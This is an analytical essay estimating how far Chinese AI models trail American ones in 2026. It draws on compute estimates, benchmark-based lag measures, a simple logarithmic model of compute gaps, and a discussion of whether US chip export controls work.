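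Reinforcement learning is mostly inference, because the model has to write out many attempts at each task. When the task is to fix software, each attempt also needs a sandbox, a temporary computer where the model can run programs. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026) reports that Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes while training and evaluating K3, and that a sandbox could spend up to 98% of its time waiting for the model to write its next step. Moonshot saved memory and ordinary processors by freezing the waiting sandboxes, but the AI chips still had to generate every token.

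Chips generate text inefficiently because memory bandwidth limits their speed. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning reaches at most 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. If each of the 51 million sandboxes involved generating 100,000 tokens, this would take only about 5% as many operations as the illustrative pre-training run, but at 5% of peak speed it would take about 40% as much chip time. Moonshot then used much more post-training compute for K3.1 Pro, all of it on chips that could otherwise have served subscribers.

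American labs face the same conflict, as Anthropic's usage limits showed, but they can more easily use their revenue to get more chips. A Chinese lab with plenty of paying customers still can't freely buy Nvidia's best hardware, and since November it can't easily rent a large cluster abroad either. Without a licence, a foreign data centre may offer at most 758 H100s, which would hold 21 copies of K3.1 Pro with little memory left for conversations.

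Moonshot has some ways around this. Wu and colleagues found that in June it was advertising for staff to obtain cloud capacity and combine it with its own data centres. Chinese chips are also best suited to inference. Because Moonshot publishes its weights, other companies can run Kimi on their own chips, including chips that Moonshot couldn't buy. That spreads the model without using Moonshot's capacity, but much of the revenue goes to the host. Moonshot tries to recover some of it through K3's licence, which requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate commercial agreement with Moonshot.

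## How far Chinese models trail, and how much chips explain

On most measures from 2026, the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind the best publicly available American models. American companies have roughly 6 to 14 times as much compute as Chinese ones, depending on what one counts. That difference is more than enough to explain the lag. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from export controls, because Chinese labs also have less money.

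### China's compute by source

ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The table gives ChinaTalk's median estimate for each source.

| Source | H100e | 90% interval | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | how many A100s went to China |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | how much smuggling goes unnoticed |
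| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | whether the chips are as fast as advertised |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | what small cloud companies rent to Chinese customers |

In a companion article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors compared results only after both had finished. The match is encouraging, but it is partly luck because the ranges are so wide. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

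A speech on a Chinese government website put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals half as many.

ChinaTalk may count some chips twice. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba in Southeast Asia and allegedly sent others to China, so the same chip could appear as both rented and smuggled. ChinaTalk also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. It doubts that Chinese labs can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data to another country causes delays. That is probably too pessimistic, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre.

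Epoch AI's estimate is much lower. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. This excludes smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Alibaba's and Baidu's chip units. ChinaTalk puts the smaller designers' chips at about 200,000 H100e.

The ratio between the two countries therefore depends on the method.

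| What is counted | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, end of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers) | just over 5% | 14 to 1 |
| Location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Access, end of 2025 | at most 86% (everyone else) | 14% | at most 6 to 1 |

The location figures come from customs records, and Epoch AI includes the chips China makes itself. Other writers use ratios in the same range. Dan Wang gives roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives nine to one.

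China's share of the world's AI computing power probably fell in 2026. A forecast from early in the year had China acquiring 320,000 B300-equivalents, or about 800,000 H100e if each B300 counts as 2.5. It expected 60% of these to be H200s and only a quarter to be Ascends, but Beijing then kept out most of the H200s. Later figures suggest China acquired up to 60,000 H200s, 880,000 H100e of Ascends and perhaps 600,000 H100e of smuggled chips. That makes about 1.5 million H100e, although the smuggling figure is probably too high and Huawei won't have delivered every chip it made. If rentals abroad stayed level, China would end the year with about 4.3 million H100e. The world's total has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate it would reach 52 million H100e, and China's share would fall from 14% to about 8%.

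China's chips are also spread more thinly than national totals show. The five leading American labs used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese companies and all their uses of AI. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

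### Measures of the lag

A Chinese model's lag is how much earlier an American model first reached the same score. The measured lag depends heavily on which tests go into the score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so a model gains more from doing well on harder benchmarks. Using the index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

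The Commerce Department's CAISI uses a similar method, borrowed from school testing, for its official evaluations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

NIST's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek's V4-Pro comes from fitting a formula to results in five fields. NIST gives V4-Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 12 times as high as V4-Pro's.

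Moonshot's K3 did better, with a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Other recent work compares open models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because the best open models have mostly been Chinese. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at hacking and related skills.

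| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Chinese and American, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, ECI | open and closed, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4-Pro, spring 2026 | 8 months |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Mozilla, task length | open and closed, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
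| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

The measured lag grows every day until the next release. Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro, for example, rose from 64 to 93 days in the month after Moonshot published the weights. Averages over several releases are therefore more reliable than a measurement from a single day.

It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

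The gap in what models can do can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, because the best models have been improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The rate was about 19 points a year between August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and November 2026, when Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to more than six points, compared with fewer than five at the earlier rate.

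### Why the true lag may be longer

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train for well-known tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4-Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models. CAISI, which had committed to its own set of tests in advance, found an eight-month gap. The difference is clearest in programming. V4-Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, but they scored 44% and 78% on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites programs in another language.

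CAISI has a stake in the result, but an unofficial analysis found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The gap can be wider on private benchmarks even if they are no harder, because developers can't practise on questions they haven't seen.

The measured gap between K3, released in July, and American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public American models at designing web pages, in tests by the evaluator Arena. By scaling01's calculations, K3 trailed by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. But 58% of that index consisted of agent tasks and short programming problems, skills that labs can improve relatively easily through reinforcement learning. In difficult mathematics,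 K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

American labs also have models that the public can't use. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, on 9 June. Measuring the Chinese lag from Fable 5's release instead of from the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview makes it three and a half months shorter. Chinese labs also use their models before release, so correcting for this would add less than three and a half months to the lag, but no Chinese lab is known to have held back a comparable model for so long.

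Comparing when models gained a real ability gives a useful check on the benchmarks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It concluded in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, a little over five months after the Mythos announcement and almost seven after Anthropic's staff got access. That agrees well with Barry's six to seven months.

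### What a gap in compute should do

A simple model gives an idea of the lag to expect. Suppose a leader has R times as much compute as a follower, and both sides add hardware and improve their methods at the same pace. Suppose also that a model's ability depends only on effective compute, which is hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

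lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g

As an illustration, let hardware grow 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so that g is 12. A tenfold gap then gives

ln 10 ÷ ln 12 = 0.93 years

or about 11 months. If copying and distillation save the follower a factor of 3, the effective gap shrinks to 3.3-fold and the lag to about 6 months.

These growth rates are rough. The wiki page *Compute & Hardware* gives 4- to 5-fold yearly growth in training compute and an efficiency doubling time of 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grows 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The leading labs' hardware fleets have grown about 4-fold a year, but new capacity added worldwide has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how the answer changes with these rates.

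| Compute gap | Hardware growth | Efficiency growth | Lag without copying | Lag if copying saves a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 3-fold | 11 months | 6 months |
| 7-fold | 4-fold | 3-fold | 9 months | 4 months |
| 14-fold | 4-fold | 3-fold | 13 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 14 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 1.8-fold | 14 months | 7 months |
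| 10-fold | 4-fold | 5.3-fold | 9 months | 5 months |

The measured lags of three to eight months fit the last column better. In this model, the compute gap alone would produce a longer lag, so something else must be shortening it. Copying is the obvious candidate, and a factor of 3 is in line with Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold. But better engineering in China would have the same effect, as would American labs' habit of holding back their best models, and the model can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

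*My bets on open models mid 2026*, a summary of predictions by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes him as finding it "surprising" that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given their advantage in compute. The logarithmic relationship between compute and lag helps explain this, because even large changes in compute change the lag only a little. If the compute gap grows from 7-fold to 10-fold, the lag increases by less than two months, which the measurements above could easily miss. Another reason is that chips bought this year mostly affect next year's models.

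### Money, talent, timing and choice

Chinese labs might trail even if they could buy any chip. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* cites limited capital, especially for start-ups, as a constraint alongside export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, and four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

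The model can separate the two causes if one assumes how large the gap would be without controls:

lag due to controls = ln(actual gap ÷ gap due to money alone) ÷ ln g

Suppose the actual gap is tenfold. Microsoft's spending in 2025 was 4.5 times Alibaba's yearly plan. If the gap without the controls would have matched that ratio, the controls account for about four months of the lag. The four companies' average spending for 2026 is about nine times Alibaba's plan. If the gap would have matched that ratio instead, the controls account for less than half a month.

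The larger figure is probably nearer the truth for China's big companies. Alibaba's investment plan itself depends on the controls, because a company that can't buy chips has less to spend money on. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than $35 billion of Nvidia workstation cards in 2026, about twice Alibaba's planned yearly investment, and Nvidia couldn't deliver most of them. For start-ups such as MiniMax, money matters more. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert likewise treats the long-run contest as mainly economic, since revenue pays for further investment.

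The French lab Mistral is a comparison case because it is free to buy any chip but has much less money than the American leaders. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on the ECI in May 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 almost eight months earlier, so Mistral was about as far behind as the Chinese average. Medium 3 also scored lower than DeepSeek's R1, which had scored 139.3 in January. Being allowed to buy chips evidently doesn't help much without the money to buy them, and Amazon's Ergo shows that even having both doesn't guarantee a leading model. But the Mistral score is for one mid-sized model from a year and a half ago, and Mistral may not have been aiming for the frontier.

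The effects of talent and chips are difficult to separate. American labs pay more, and Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Wang thinks that access to more compute helps attract them. If so, China loses some researchers because of the controls, and part of the difference in talent is itself an effect of chips.

A late start explains less of Chinese labs' lag than it might seem to, because a newcomer with enough chips could catch up in two years, though at great expense. Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year DeepSeek and Moonshot started. By July 2025, xAI had released Grok 4, which scored 147.4 on the ECI, slightly above OpenAI's o3, the best earlier model in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 125 times as much training compute as DeepSeek's R1.

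Some Chinese labs may also trail because they prefer to compete on price. CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. But a focus on price doesn't explain why K3 trails, since K3 is large and expensive to run. Publishing the weights doesn't seem to make models less capable either. In late 2025, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's open Kimi K2 Thinking had almost the same ECI score, about 145.

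### What Chinese developers say

Tang Jie of Z.ai said early in 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening". The compute figures support this better than the benchmarks do. On the ECI, the average lag since January has been shorter than in earlier years, although the recent figure compares open and closed models rather than American and Chinese ones.

Other developers have been more specific about chips. DeepSeek blamed American rules for the size of its V3 cluster, and Moonshot blamed a compute shortage when it stopped taking new subscribers. DeepSeek also conceded that V4-Pro was some months behind.

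When companies selling models say they are behind, they are arguing against their commercial interest, so these statements are fairly good evidence that the gap is real. They are weaker evidence of its cause, because a lab that wants money from investors or help from the state may gain by stressing a chip shortage, and blaming American rules is easier than admitting a mistake.

### Do the controls work?

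The case for the controls rests mainly on how much computing power Chinese developers can get. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls have substantially slowed China's progress, despite late and leaky enforcement. According to RAND, China still produces good models because the controls affect a whole ecosystem more than a single training run. Moonshot fits this explanation, since it could train K3 but couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use it.

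Chinese chip production hasn't filled the gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) argues that Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 because export controls restrict its most important ways to expand.

Critics of export controls reply that scarcity has made Chinese labs more efficient and given Huawei a protected market. Their best evidence for the efficiency claim is that the measured lag didn't grow in 2026, even though China's share of the world's compute probably fell. But American labs can adopt many of the same efficiency methods. The evidence on self-reliance is stronger, since Huawei sells every Ascend chip it can make and DeepSeek now writes and gives away software for those chips.

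The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Controls can reduce China's compute today and still lead to a larger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. The evidence favours the view that controls have so far lengthened the lag, probably by a few months. The same model gives rough estimates of the effects of individual policies. If the remote-access rule removed all the compute that ChinaTalk counts as rented abroad, China's total would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100e and the lag would grow by about two months. Importing 3 million H200s, the number McGuire considered, would have raised the estimated total for the end of 2026 from 4.3 to 7.3 million H100e and shortened the lag by about two and a half months. Both estimates treat China's compute as a single pool, so they understate the effect on a company like ByteDance that depends heavily on one source.

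A lead of a few months can help defenders if they use it. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. But the lead was short, and in an Epoch AI test GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's researchers bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Chip controls delayed this ability at most, and they can't remove it now that attackers can download the model.

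Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack considers this a more important American advantage than a few months of research, because more copies can do more work across the economy and more AI research. If AI takes over much of that research, the two sides may no longer improve at the same pace, as the model assumes. Suppose effective compute grew 12-fold a year in the United States but only 8-fold in China. The lag would then increase by

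ln(12 ÷ 8) ÷ ln 12 = 0.16 years

or about two months, every year. Nobody has measured such a difference so far, and faster copying or more Chinese chips could cancel it out.
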